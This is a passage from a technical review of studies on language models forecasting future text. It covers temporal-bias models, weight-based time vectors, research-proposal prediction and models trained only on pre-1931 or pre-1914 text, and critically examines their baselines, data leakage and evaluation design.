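| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 47.7% | 46.9% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48.0% | 46.2% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 47.5% | 45.3% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 48.8% | 46.9% | 51.8% |
| Time-R1, 3 billion | 48.9% | 47.8% | 50.8% |

Liu and colleagues made Time-R1 by training the first model in the table to infer the dates of news articles. They take its top score as strong evidence that this skill carries over to writing about the future, but the scores are too close to support that conclusion. Time-R1 leads DeepSeek-V3 by 0.09 points, and all eight averages lie within two points of each other. The same model's score often varies more than that from month to month.

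The comparison also lacks a persistence baseline. An item about trade talks between two governments will resemble some article in any month's newspaper. Liu and colleagues could have scored real headlines from late 2023 against the news of late 2024, or the generated items against the wrong month. If these had also reached 48%, the score would measure only whether a text resembles news in general. Without such a comparison, the result fits both extrapolation and repetition of the recent past. DeepSeek-V3, whose cutoff Liu and colleagues give as July 2024, is the only model whose score clearly declines, from about 51% in the first two months to 47% in the last. A model that repeats the recent past would be expected to decline this way, but with 40 items a month the drop could be chance.

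The dating task has a similar weakness. The models received real headlines and summaries from the seven test months and had to name the month. The score was e^(−0.1 × months of error), plus up to 0.1 for correct formatting. Time-R1 scored 0.778 and DeepSeek-R1 0.750. If the articles were spread evenly over the seven months, a program that always answered July 2024, the last month of real news in Time-R1's training, would score about 0.784. One that always answered November would score about 0.95. For months after July, Time-R1 trained on invented articles that DeepSeek-V3 had written based on news from May to July 2024.

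Related tests give a model more than a date. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models recent machine-learning papers and asked for five ideas that researchers would soon pursue. Given a one-paragraph summary of recent work, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model produced at least one idea that matched a later paper in 95% of cases, compared with 76% for the much stronger GPT-4.1. A separate assessment found that Qwen's ideas were broader, which makes a match easier. Any score based on resemblance to later documents can reward vagueness in this way. In *PreScience* (2026), a model must write the title and abstract of a real later paper, given the earlier papers that influenced it most. That selection contains information from the future, because nobody could have made it before the later paper existed.

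Researchers can also check forecasts contained in text set in the future. In *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) asked OpenAI's models, whose training data then ended in September 2021, about events of 2022. GPT-4 was more accurate when it wrote a story in which characters looked back on those events than when it had to predict them directly. This may be partly because developers train chatbots to be cautious about predictions, and a story avoids that caution. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), newer models did better with direct questions than with stories. OpenAI's o3 did better than GPT-4.1 and the smaller o4-mini on direct questions, but worse than both when the forecast had to be written as a script. The documents a model writes about the future may therefore understate how well it can predict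 that future.

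## Models built to forecast the next period's documents

A time-aware model receives a date and has to learn from its training text how writing differs between dates. Li and Flanigan gave their models more help by supplying a year-by-year record of how people had used each word. They trained the models to predict the abstracts of the next year's papers, a task they call future language modeling and were the first to define formally.

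### A bias for every word

Besides the words so far in the same document, a future language model uses all the documents from earlier years. Let x₁ … xₖ₋₁ be the words so far in a document from year i, and let D₁ … Dᵢ₋₁ be the collections of documents from the years before it. The task is to estimate

P(xₖ | x₁ … xₖ₋₁, D₁ … Dᵢ₋₁)

for the documents of year i. Researchers can score such a model with the usual loss once those documents exist.

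Li and Flanigan started from GPT-2. At each position, GPT-2 gives every word w a score, which is the dot product of a vector E_w for that word and a vector H for the text so far. Their models add a number B_w, called the temporal bias, to the score before turning the scores into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(E_w · H + B_w) / sum over all words v of exp(E_v · H + B_v)

(The printed equations omit the exponentials. Without them the results could be negative, so they would not be probabilities.)

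A bias of B multiplies a word's odds by e^B relative to words with no bias. In the earlier example of a word whose frequency rises from 2 to 3 to 4 per thousand, a bias of 0.29 raises the undated model's prediction from 3 to 4 (the persistence forecast), and a bias of 0.51 raises it from 3 to 5 (the trend forecast).

The word-frequency model calculates the bias, B_w, with a small LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary. For each word, the sequence is the logarithm of its frequency in each of the last few years. A learned vector then turns the final summary into B_w. The same LSTM handles every word, so it can learn how long a rise in frequency usually lasts and apply this to a word that has only begun to spread.

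The contextual model replaces the frequencies with averaged embeddings. Li and Flanigan tuned a separate copy of RoBERTa, a masked model similar to BERT, on each year's abstracts. They then averaged the embeddings that each copy produced for a word across all of the word's occurrences. These embeddings depend on the surrounding words, so the average for "language" would shift as researchers began to write about "language model pretraining".

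In both of these models, a word has the same bias at every position in an abstract. A model that expects "summarization" to become more common therefore makes it more likely even in an abstract about something else. This causes the incoherent use of fashionable terms described earlier. The gated model fixes the problem by making the bias depend on the text so far:

B_w = α × σ(H · C b_w) × (E_w · D b_w)

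In this formula, b_w is a vector that the model derives from the LSTM's output for the word, C and D are learned matrices, and α is a constant. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so the middle factor works as a gate that controls how much of the bias the model applies to GPT-2's own prediction, from almost none near 0 to almost all near 1.

### Results on abstracts from 2021

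The abstracts came from the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers on language processing. Li and Flanigan trained their models on 37,816 abstracts from 2003 to 2019, used 5,919 from 2020 to choose settings, and tested on 5,529 from 2021. GPT-2 and RoBERTa both date from 2019, so their original training cannot have included text from 2021.

For comparison, Li and Flanigan tuned GPT-2 in the ordinary way, either on all the years or on only the latest ones. For the latter, they tried the most recent one to ten years and reported the best two settings. Content perplexity leaves out 1,372 general words that carry no information about a paper's ideas. For the last column, each model wrote 100 abstracts, and a program measured how much each one's content words overlapped with those of the most similar real abstract from 2021.

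| Model | Perplexity, 2020 | Perplexity, 2021 | Content perplexity, 2021 | Overlap with real abstracts, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 tuned on all years | 19.97 | 22.76 | 102.03 | 16.22 |
| GPT-2 tuned on last two years | 21.66 | 21.53 | 94.37 | 19.69 |
| GPT-2 tuned on last three years | 21.08 | 21.06 | 92.06 | 19.01 |
| Previous year's frequency as bias | 19.97 | 21.23 | 88.38 | 19.09 |
| Word-frequency LSTM | 19.97 | 20.20 | 87.68 | 19.98 |
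| Contextual model, no gate | 23.47 | 23.21 | 102.11 | 18.20 |
| Gated model | 19.66 | 19.81 | 82.43 | 20.12 |

The gated model's perplexity on 2021 abstracts was 1.25 lower than that of the best ordinary model, which was tuned on three recent years. The word-frequency LSTM alone lowered perplexity by 0.86, about two thirds as much, so most of the benefit comes from tracking word counts over time. On content words, it achieved slightly less than half of the gated model's reduction.

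The model that uses the previous year's frequency as its bias has no LSTM and cannot continue a trend, so it serves as a persistence baseline. It lowered content perplexity from 102.03 to 88.38, and the LSTM lowered it only a little further, to 87.68. The LSTM's advantage over persistence was about 0.008 natural-log units per word on content words and 0.050 on all words, so at least five-sixths of the advantage on all words must have come from general words. The LSTM seems to have learned how the standard phrasing of abstracts was changing, but very little about which research terms would become more common.

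The gated model outperforms the word-frequency LSTM mainly on content words, which makes its advantage the best evidence of forecasting in the study. However, Li and Flanigan did not test a gated model without an LSTM, which would have shown how much of the advantage came from the contexts of words in the latest year and how much from changes across several years.

The 2020 results are another reason for doubt, because the word-frequency LSTM had exactly the same perplexity that year as GPT-2 tuned on all years, although trends in word frequency should have helped then too. One possible reason is that the bias for 2021 depends on word counts from 2020, while the abstracts used for tuning ended in 2019. If Li and Flanigan did not retrain the ordinary models with the 2020 abstracts, their own models had data a year newer, and part of the gain on 2021 came from the more recent text.

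They also did not train a reference model on 2021 abstracts, so the results do not show how much of the avoidable loss remained.

### Reading the generated abstracts

On the overlap scores for generated abstracts, GPT-2 tuned on the last two years came close to the gated model (19.69 against 20.12). Tuning a model on recent abstracts therefore provides most of the available benefit for generating plausible abstracts for next year.

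Li and Flanigan also asked doctoral students in language processing to rate generated abstracts without knowing which model had written them. The students answered six yes-or-no questions about whether the topic, problem and method were clear and correct, and whether each was new. Each counted as new if the student had never seen it before or if it matched recent research.

| Model | Topic clear | Topic new | Problem clear | Problem new | Method clear | Method new |
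|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 tuned on all years | 100% | 8% | 50% | 17% | 42% | 25% |
| GPT-2 tuned on last two years | 97% | 0% | 60% | 0% | 53% | 3% |
| GPT-2 tuned on last three years | 100% | 0% | 95% | 17% | 35% | 12% |
| Word-frequency LSTM | 100% | 17% | 83% | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| Gated model | 100% | 33% | 100% | 17% | 100% | 50% |

The gated model did best overall, and the students judged half of its methods to be new. But the ratings are weak evidence of forecasting, because a method that a student has never seen may be one that nobody would ever use. The model tuned on all years produced some new topics, while the models tuned on the latest two or three years produced none. This is hard to explain if the rating question measures how up to date an abstract is.

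The sample may also have been small. Li and Flanigan report evaluating 100 abstracts per model, but every percentage for three of the five models is a rounded multiple of one-twelfth, which is more likely with about a dozen ratings than with a hundred. They did not calculate how much the students' ratings agreed.

The published examples look older than 2021. In one, the gated model describes a neural network that recognizes names using word embeddings and features of short letter sequences. In another, it describes a clustering algorithm based on word embeddings. Neither mentions pretraining, which Li and Flanigan use as their example of a fast-rising subject. These two examples resemble research from the middle of the model's training period more than a forecast of the year after it, though a few examples are not enough to show what the model usually generated.

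### Arithmetic with a model's weights

Another approach treats time as a direction in which a network's weights move. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, tuned copies of T5 on text from single years and months. They subtracted the original weights from the tuned ones and called the difference a time vector:

time vector for 2015 = weights after tuning on 2015 − original weights

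Vectors for neighbouring years were similar. The less similar two years' vectors were, the worse a model tuned on one year predicted news from the other, with correlations between −0.74 and −0.87 for three sizes of T5.

Models tuned on a single month's news also did slightly better on the same month in other years than on other months. This gain was about a seventh of the gain from tuning on the test month itself. Seasonal change is predictable, but a forecast that repeats the latest month would miss it.

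Nylund and colleagues then mixed the vectors for the first and last years of a collection:

mixed vector = α × first year's vector + (1 − α) × last year's vector

They added the mixture to the original weights and tested the result on the years in between. The table gives averages for the largest T5 model, which has three billion parameters. The news collection covers 2012 to 2016, and the collection of politicians' tweets covers 2015 to 2020.

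| Model | Perplexity on news | Score for identifying a politician's party |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned on first year | 13.92 | 0.689 |
| Tuned on last year | 13.84 | 0.697 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 13.77 | 0.777 |
| Best mixture for each year | 13.75 | 0.794 |
| Tuned on the test year | 13.65 | 0.834 |

On news, an equal mixture closed about a third of the gap between the model tuned on the last year and one tuned on the test year, and it closed more than half of the gap on the party task. This is interpolation, because the mixture used text from before and after the test year.

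To reach a later period, they used an analogy. Suppose a developer has tweets from 2015 labelled with the writer's party, but only unlabelled tweets from 2020. Each term below is a time vector, and the real formula multiplies each one by its own constant:

party classifier for 2020 ≈ party classifier for 2015 + (model of 2020 tweets − model of 2015 tweets)

The 2015 classifier provides the ability to recognize parties, and the difference in brackets represents how tweets changed between the two years. The formula requires a model tuned on text from 2020, so the method adapts a classifier to a period from which text already exists and does not forecast that period. This can still be useful, because collecting tweets costs much less than labelling them.

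The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Nylund and colleagues tried 324 combinations of constants on each target year and reported the best, so they chose the settings using the test results. Multiplying the old classifier's vector by a constant also improved the classifier on many tasks, even though this used no information about later tweets.

A true forecast would extend the path of the vectors past the last year with available text. In *Temporal Generalization*, Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) tested several methods that mix or extrapolate past weights without using future data, on tasks that included language modelling, news summarization and classifying satellite images. None consistently outperformed the latest weights. This result makes Duderstadt and Helm's proposal to extend the curve of year tokens past 2019 less likely to succeed, but does not rule it out, because the proposal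 would change only a model's input.

### Proposals for research that had not yet appeared

In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) returned to scientific papers with larger models. Their models write a structured research proposal with a hypothesis, a method, claims of novelty and an experimental plan. The researchers count a proposal as successful if it resembles a paper published after it.

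Wang and colleagues built each training example from a paper accepted at one of two machine-learning conferences in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrote the paper as a proposal and extracted a broad research question from it. Another model chose five of the paper's references that had most directly inspired it. GPT-5 then wrote reasoning that might lead from those references to the proposal. The researchers tuned three open models on 2,823 such examples to produce the reasoning and the proposal when given the question and the five references.

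The test used 819 papers from three conferences in 2025, which had accepted about 12,200 papers in total. For each generated proposal, a search program found the ten most similar papers from 2025. GPT-4.1-mini rated each paper's similarity to the proposal on a ten-point scale, and the highest rating was the proposal's score. A 5 means related work with some overlapping ideas, and a 7 means a very similar direction. The table gives the average scores multiplied by ten.

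| Method | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| References only | 52.4 | 52.9 | 51.3 |
| Question only | 60.0 | 63.3 | 62.6 |
| Question and references | 62.1 | 63.6 | 63.0 |
| Chain-of-Ideas | 59.3 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| Tuned without reasoning | 64.1 | 65.3 | 65.1 |
| Tuned with stepwise reasoning | 65.3 | 66.5 | 69.7 |

Tuning with stepwise reasoning raised the score by 3.2, 2.9 and 6.7 points over prompting the same model with the same information, and all three gains are statistically significant. The 6.7-point gain is a 10.6% improvement, or two-thirds of a point on the judge's ten-point scale. Wang and colleagues also adapted Chain-of-Ideas, an existing system for generating research ideas, to the task, but it did worse than plain prompting.

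Experts saw less of a difference. Three graduate students with experience as conference reviewers compared the same 60 pairs of proposals. Each pair addressed one question, with one proposal from the tuned 14-billion-parameter model and one from the untuned version. By majority vote, the students preferred the tuned model's proposal in 31 pairs and the untuned model's in 26, with three ties. The tuned model's win rate was therefore 54%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 66%, which is compatible with no preference. The students were also choosing the better proposal, which may not be the better forecast.

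### Foresight or topical persistence

Most of a proposal's score comes from the research question. The untuned 14-billion-parameter model scored 62.6 without any references, almost as high as with them. Wang and colleagues had extracted each question from a 2025 paper that the search program could also find. One question was whether language models can improve their reasoning by choosing among diverse strategies instead of relying mainly on deduction. Anyone who asks this question has already predicted much of the paper. The choice of references also reflects hindsight, as in *PreScience*.

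The untuned models received the same questions and references, so this help does not explain the gains from tuning, but two other causes could. The training examples taught the models the format in which GPT-4.1 rewrites papers, and a proposal that reads more like a real paper may get a higher similarity rating. The examples also added knowledge from 2024, which would help even if the model predicted no change from 2024 to 2025. Wang and colleagues did not tune the same models on papers from 2021, which would have shown how much the format contributes.

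Like Liu and colleagues in their comparison of generated news, they also left out a persistence baseline, so high scores may only reflect topics that last from one year to the next. They could have scored real papers from 2024 against the 2025 collection. *PreScience* provides such a baseline for its related task of writing the abstract of one particular later paper, where a judge rated the similarity from 1 to 10.

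| Text compared with the later abstract | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A random paper from the same broad field | 1.27 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion parameters, tuned for the task | 3.99 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters, tuned for the task | 4.03 |
| One of the influential references, copied unchanged | 4.31 |
| GPT-4o | 4.71 |
| GPT-5 | 5.64 |
| GPT-5 with tools to search the earlier literature | 5.86 |

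The two small tuned models did worse than copying an old paper. Wang and colleagues tuned models of similar size but scored them more leniently, since a proposal may match any paper in the collection. GPT-5 beat the copied reference by 1.3 points, so it adds something beyond the topic of its sources. It could do this by combining ideas from references that someone chose with hindsight.

Leakage is unlikely to explain GPT-5's result, because the model's training data ended in September 2024 and the test papers first appeared online in October or later. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model whose training data overlap with the test period, scored 5.60, slightly less than GPT-5.

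Leakage is a more serious possibility in the study of research proposals. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists December 2023 as the developer's stated cutoff for the Llama model, which is early enough for a test on papers from 2025 conferences. It found no stated cutoff for a related Qwen2.5 model. *ORQA* (2026), which infers missing cutoffs from release dates, lists October 2024 for Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. But that model came out in September 2024, according to *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), so its real cutoff must be earlier. Its training data could still include preprints of papers accepted for 2025 conferences.

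One of Wang and colleagues' two case studies involves such a paper. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) shows that a few components of a language model, called retrieval heads, copy information from distant parts of a long text. The tuned model generated a proposal to study "Long-Context Retrieval Heads", and its hypothesis received 9 out of 10. The paper was online in April 2024, five months before the release of Qwen2.5, and the 2024 papers used for tuning may have discussed it too. The model may therefore have learned the term from that paper or from discussions of it, although Wang and colleagues present the match as agreement with later human research. A conference date is a poor guide to when an idea became public, and the best match in the case studies may not be a forecast.

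Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their score for resemblance to later papers rewards mainstream, incremental work and gives a low score to an original proposal that nobody pursues. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) matched generated ideas with papers from the following 30 months and gave more weight to papers with more citations or acceptance at a conference. Ideas that a language model judged more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29). Jiang concludes that language models overrate ideas that sound new but never lead to real research. The correlation would also arise if the matching favoured ideas close to existing work.

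### Forecasts that do not start from a later paper

Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026) built the 500 tasks in *ForeSci* from papers published before a cutoff in late 2025 and used later papers only for scoring. In one kind of task, a model predicts which research direction from a fixed list will gain the most momentum in the next three or six months. The researchers tested four large models on their own and as part of research agents, which search and analyse the earlier literature before answering.

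On a scale from 0 to 1, the models alone scored between 0.59 and 0.63 for agreement with later developments. Using an agent changed the score by between −0.003 and +0.071, depending on the model and the agent. A program trained on human ratings estimated that reviewers would usually find the agents' answers more persuasive, so persuasiveness is a poor guide to accuracy. One agent ranked the evaluation of robots and other physical systems last because the tools were immature, but this gap became a top priority in later research. The answer relied on the field's present state to predict its future, which is how persistence forecasts fail.

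Tian and colleagues did not compare the models with a simple program that picks whichever direction was growing fastest before the cutoff, so it is unclear whether a score of 0.63 requires more than extending trends.

*PreScience* measures how the share of artificial-intelligence papers on each of 202 topics changed between the year to September 2024 and the following year. A straight line fitted to each topic's monthly counts explained 15% of the variation in these changes, and 19% for pairs of topics that occur together. A persistence forecast explains none of the variation because it predicts no change for every topic. Extrapolation therefore does better than persistence, but a linear trend leaves most of the variation unexplained.

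The same project also simulated a year of research. Starting from the literature as it stood on 1 October 2024, a program set how many papers would appear each day, predicted who would co-write them and selected the earlier work they would build on. GPT-5 then wrote the titles and abstracts. The program added the new papers to the literature so that later papers could build on them. The researchers repeated the simulation six times.

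The generated papers were less varied than the real papers of the same months. They also became less novel over the year when compared with everything written so far, including the other generated papers. Most of this decline disappeared when the researchers compared them only with the real literature from before October 2024, so the generated papers were becoming more like one another rather than more like older research. The predicted groups of authors and references were more varied than the real ones, so the lack of variety seems to come mainly from the way GPT-5 turns those inputs into a paper.

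## Models trained only on historical text

Researchers can check a current model's forecasts only up to the present day, usually a year or two after its training cutoff. If they train a model from scratch on text from before 1931, they can compare its predictions with almost a century of later text. They can therefore test predictions over decades, long enough for trends to end and for governments, borders and technologies to change.

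Prompting a modern model to answer as if it were 1930 is a poor substitute for training a model only on text from before then. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove what a modern model has learned about later events. They compare such a model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget that the Second World War followed. A model trained only on old text should have no knowledge of later events.

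However, these models are weaker. The software that turns scans of old books and newspapers into text makes many errors. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained models on machine-read and hand-typed versions of the same old texts. With the same amount of computation, the machine-read version gave only 30% of the performance of the hand-typed one, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Underwood and colleagues concluded that historical-text models cannot compete with commercial ones at free-form writing. A model may therefore fail to forecast because it is generally weak.

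### Talkie and events after 1930

Levine and colleagues built Talkie, the largest historical-text model they know of. It has 13 billion parameters, and they trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to that date had entered the public domain in the United States.

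One test of how well Talkie anticipates the future used nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". The test measured Talkie's loss on each description in bits per byte and averaged the results by the decade of the event. The loss rose after the training cutoff, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Most of an event description is ordinary English, which a model trained on text up to 1930 can predict regardless of what happened later. This limits its loss to roughly that of a model that knows the language but nothing about the period. Talkie's loss may have reached that limit by the events of the 1960s, in which case its knowledge of the world in 1930 no longer helped.

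However, a flat loss curve over long horizons is not a sign of poor forecasting, because an ideal forecaster's loss would level off too. In the earlier example of an office that may change hands, the calibrated forecaster's expected loss peaks at 3.46 bits after about eight years and then settles at 3.32 bits, the loss when ten successors are equally likely.

The mix of events may also have changed. The 1950s and 1960s brought space flights and hydrogen bombs, whose names did not exist in 1930, while a later decade's list might contain more elections, deaths and court rulings of a familiar kind. Levine and colleagues did not break the results down by type of event, so the newspaper's choice of events could explain the plateau. A change in writing style is a less likely cause, because modern editors presumably wrote all the descriptions, even those of events from the 1850s.

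Leakage could also have changed the shape of the curve. Talkie has learned some details of the Second World War and the years just after it, which its training text should not contain. This leakage would lower its loss on events of the 1940s and make the later rise look steeper than it would otherwise.

Scoring a second model on the same descriptions would help to separate these explanations. Levine and colleagues trained a suitable "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and amount of computation as Talkie. Talkie did worse than the twin on average in general tests, but their chart of events shows only Talkie. If the twin's loss also rose for the 1960s, those descriptions would simply be harder to predict. If it stayed level, Talkie's rise would be excess loss, though this would still include loss from news that nobody could have foreseen. The twin is public, and talkie-lm's *talkie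 13b*, the models' download page, offers it for such comparisons.

### TypewriterLM and a modern baseline

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *A Language Model from 1913*, with a modern model for comparison. Their own model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters. They trained it for about two and a half passes over 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. For the test, they collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the 18th to 21st centuries.

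The table gives each model's average loss in bits per byte on events before and after its own cutoff. The models have different cutoffs, so the events in each column differ from model to model.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 1.650 | 1.960 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 1.455 | 2.038 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 1.235 | 1.604 |
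| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 1.138 | 1.605 |
| Llama 3.1 | 2023 | 8 billion | 0.855 | 1.214 |

Llama's loss was roughly level across the three centuries and fell slightly for recent decades. The later descriptions are therefore not inherently harder to predict, and the rise in the historical models' loss must come from what those models lack. But Llama was probably trained on the Wikipedia timelines, which contain the answers, so a good forecaster from 1913 could not have matched its loss.

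The historical models' loss began to rise shortly before their cutoffs. People keep writing about an event for years, so a collection that ends in 1913 contains few accounts of 1910. Most of TypewriterLM's training text also comes from the 19th century. The years just before its cutoff are therefore among the periods it models least well, which would make even a persistence forecast from 1913 difficult.

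Llama's loss was 42% higher on events after its 2023 cutoff than on earlier ones, almost the same as Talkie's 41% increase over 95 years. The Llama figure is based on only 38 events. If this result held for more events, it would suggest that much of the loss comes from never having read about an event, however soon after the cutoff it happened.

The order of the test text limits how well the scores measure extrapolation. Luo and colleagues gave each model the words "What do you think about the following event", then scored how well it predicted the event's description and a closing sentence that gave the year. The model therefore had to predict the description before it saw the date, and it had no reason to expect an event from the future. The studies that score undated news have the same weakness.

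The year also adds to the loss, because a model trained on text up to 1913 assigns a low probability to 1957 as the year an event took place. If the description is 60 bytes long, the closing sentence brings the scored text to about 85 bytes. If the year also takes 10 bits more to encode than a familiar one would, it alone adds 0.12 bits per byte, a third of TypewriterLM's increase. Luo and colleagues could have avoided both problems by putting the year first and scoring only the description.

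Modern wording also puts these models at a disadvantage, even when the subject is timeless. Luo and colleagues took questions about everyday activities from a common-sense test and rewrote some of them in the prose of about 1800. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while a modern Qwen model's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

### New words and new events

A high loss on a later event may show only that the event's name is unfamiliar to the model. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, examined this with small models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918. He wrote period-style sentences using 14 words or phrases from that time and 14 from after 1918, then measured the models' loss on each one in bits per byte. He also scored the same sentences with two modern Polish models, Bielik and papuGaPT2.

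| Model | Parameters | Period words | Later words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wieszcz-XIX | 349 million | 0.886 | 3.947 |
| Bielik | 1.6 billion | 1.390 | 1.263 |
| papuGaPT2 | 124 million | 1.502 | 1.222 |

The historical model predicted period words better than the modern models did, and later words much worse. A difference in general quality would have shifted the results for both sets of words in the same direction. Kocur had used some of the later words to remove documents from the training text, which could have exaggerated the gap, so he repeated the test with 14 other later words, including the Polish words for penicillin, radar and supermarket. The result was almost the same, at 3.997.

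Scores for individual terms vary widely around the average. The Polish for "second world war" scored only 0.73 bits per byte, lower than the average period word, because each of its words was common in 1900. The abbreviation for the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, scored 8.17. But a world war is at least as important a change as a new abbreviation, so Talkie's curve may partly reflect how many new names each decade's descriptions contain.

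A better test of foresight would pair each real description with a false one that uses the same vocabulary, for example by swapping the winner and loser of a war, and check whether the model gives the real version a higher probability. Because both versions would contain the same unfamiliar names, a model would do better than chance only if it had learned something about how events tend to turn out, or if the answer had leaked into its training data.

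### Asking historical models about the future

Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether a model trained only on historical text can arrive at inventions made after its cutoff. Their examples are a helicopter patent from 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and a 1942 patent for photocopying. They also quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They report no results for any of these tests.

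One experiment tested whether models trained only on text from before 1931 could write programs in Python, a language from the 1990s. Each model received a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved a small share of the problems, and larger models did slightly better. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, Talkie, one of the models, received a program that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet and changed a plus sign to a minus to write a program that shifts it back. This shows that Talkie could apply a new notation after seeing examples, but not that it could have anticipated programming.

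Göttlich and colleagues' Ranke-4B project comes closer to the right design for forecasting. It is a family of four-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. A later model could serve as the reference for an earlier one on the same events, without the differences in design and language that separate Talkie from Llama. Göttlich and colleagues list election forecasts among the aims of such work, but their account includes no forecasting results.

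The remaining evidence is a handful of individual answers. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks our world looks like in 2026* quotes Talkie's answer that a second world war is unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", along with its warning of lasting hostility in Europe. Many people held that view in 1930, and a calibrated forecaster might have agreed. One answer does not show what probability the model assigns to a war. The example also shows that leaked facts do not always affect a forecast, since Talkie has learned details of the second world war.

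Kocur had his largest model continue eight sentences whose natural endings are facts from after 1918. It continued each as if it described something from the model's own period. It dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669 and wrote about a union of royal houses. This is what the recent-past reading predicts, but the model is small, and the sentences gave no future date, so it had no information placing the events after its cutoff.

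### How later text gets into an old collection

A model can appear to predict events if text from after its intended training period leaks into its training data. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, Talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, and listed laws from his New Deal. Levine and colleagues found this knowledge most clearly in an earlier, seven-billion-parameter version. The 13-billion-parameter version also has some knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany.

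They name two ways this can happen. A library may record the wrong date for a modern document, or an old book may include an introduction or footnotes that an editor added decades later. They did not trace Talkie's knowledge to particular documents. They had filtered the training text with a classifier that looks for short sequences of words that would be out of place before 1931 and removes whole documents, but it evidently missed some.

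Luo and colleagues traced two of their leaks to their filter's use of the main date in the library's record, which for a journal or series can be the year it began. A volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series dating from 1882, describes the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918. A later volume of the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789, mentions the Civil Rights Act of 1964. An earlier version of TypewriterLM could explain that act, which was passed half a century after the model's supposed cutoff.

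The Ranke-4B team is more cautious about dates. Göttlich wrote on the forum Hacker News that they drop documents whose source marks the date as uncertain, and use the latest date when there are several (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025). This still leaves documents whose source gives a wrong date without marking it as uncertain.

Kocur's audit shows that a thorough check takes a lot of work. He searched the collection for words such as "Hitler" and "Gestapo", for ISBN numbers and for years after 1918. Some obvious search terms were useless, since "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914 and the telephone is mentioned in more than 72,000 documents. When a document contained an ambiguous word such as "television", he removed it only if it mostly used a spelling that became standard in 1918.

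Years were even less reliable. One encyclopedia seemed to mention 1989 because the scanning software had misread 1289. Other documents correctly gave dates that were still in the future, such as a 1908 loan with repayments until 1968 and a humorous 1905 story set in 1953. Removing every document with a late date would delete some of the few passages in which people of the time wrote about the future, and a model needs these to learn how they thought about it.

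The audit removed 3,733 documents, or 2.47% of the text, including some duplicates. "Hitler" appeared in 331 documents before the audit and in none afterward. Kocur later examined one of his two sources, a library of transcribed literature, and found 90 documents that were certainly newer than the cutoff, including translations of Proust from the late 1930s. These make up 0.04% of the collection. Counting every work whose author or translator lived past 1918 as newer gives an upper limit of 0.38% for that source. The other source could still contain newer text that has no modern words or dates.

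Modern knowledge can also enter a model during training after the initial stage. Levine and colleagues used questions and answers from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias to teach Talkie to hold conversations, but they used Anthropic's Claude models to judge its replies and supply practice conversations. After this training, the smaller Talkie wrote in the numbered lists typical of modern websites. Luo and colleagues were stricter and accepted an answer for training only if its words came from a passage written before 1914, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". They still used modern models to write some of the questions and judge the results.

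Levine and colleagues found that modern AI systems read old pages more accurately than older software but sometimes insert modern facts into the text. The team is therefore developing its own scanning system for historical documents.

### Checking what a model should not know

Luo and colleagues also used their events for a recall test, asking each model whether it knew of an event, what it was and when it took place. They excluded events whose description includes a year and events that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a modern Google model, could not answer questions about, leaving 1,744. Gemini graded the answers. The strict standard requires the correct year and a correct detail that was not in the question, while the relaxed standard requires only the detail.

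| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, before conversation training | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Talkie, after conversation training | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM, larger training set for conversation | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

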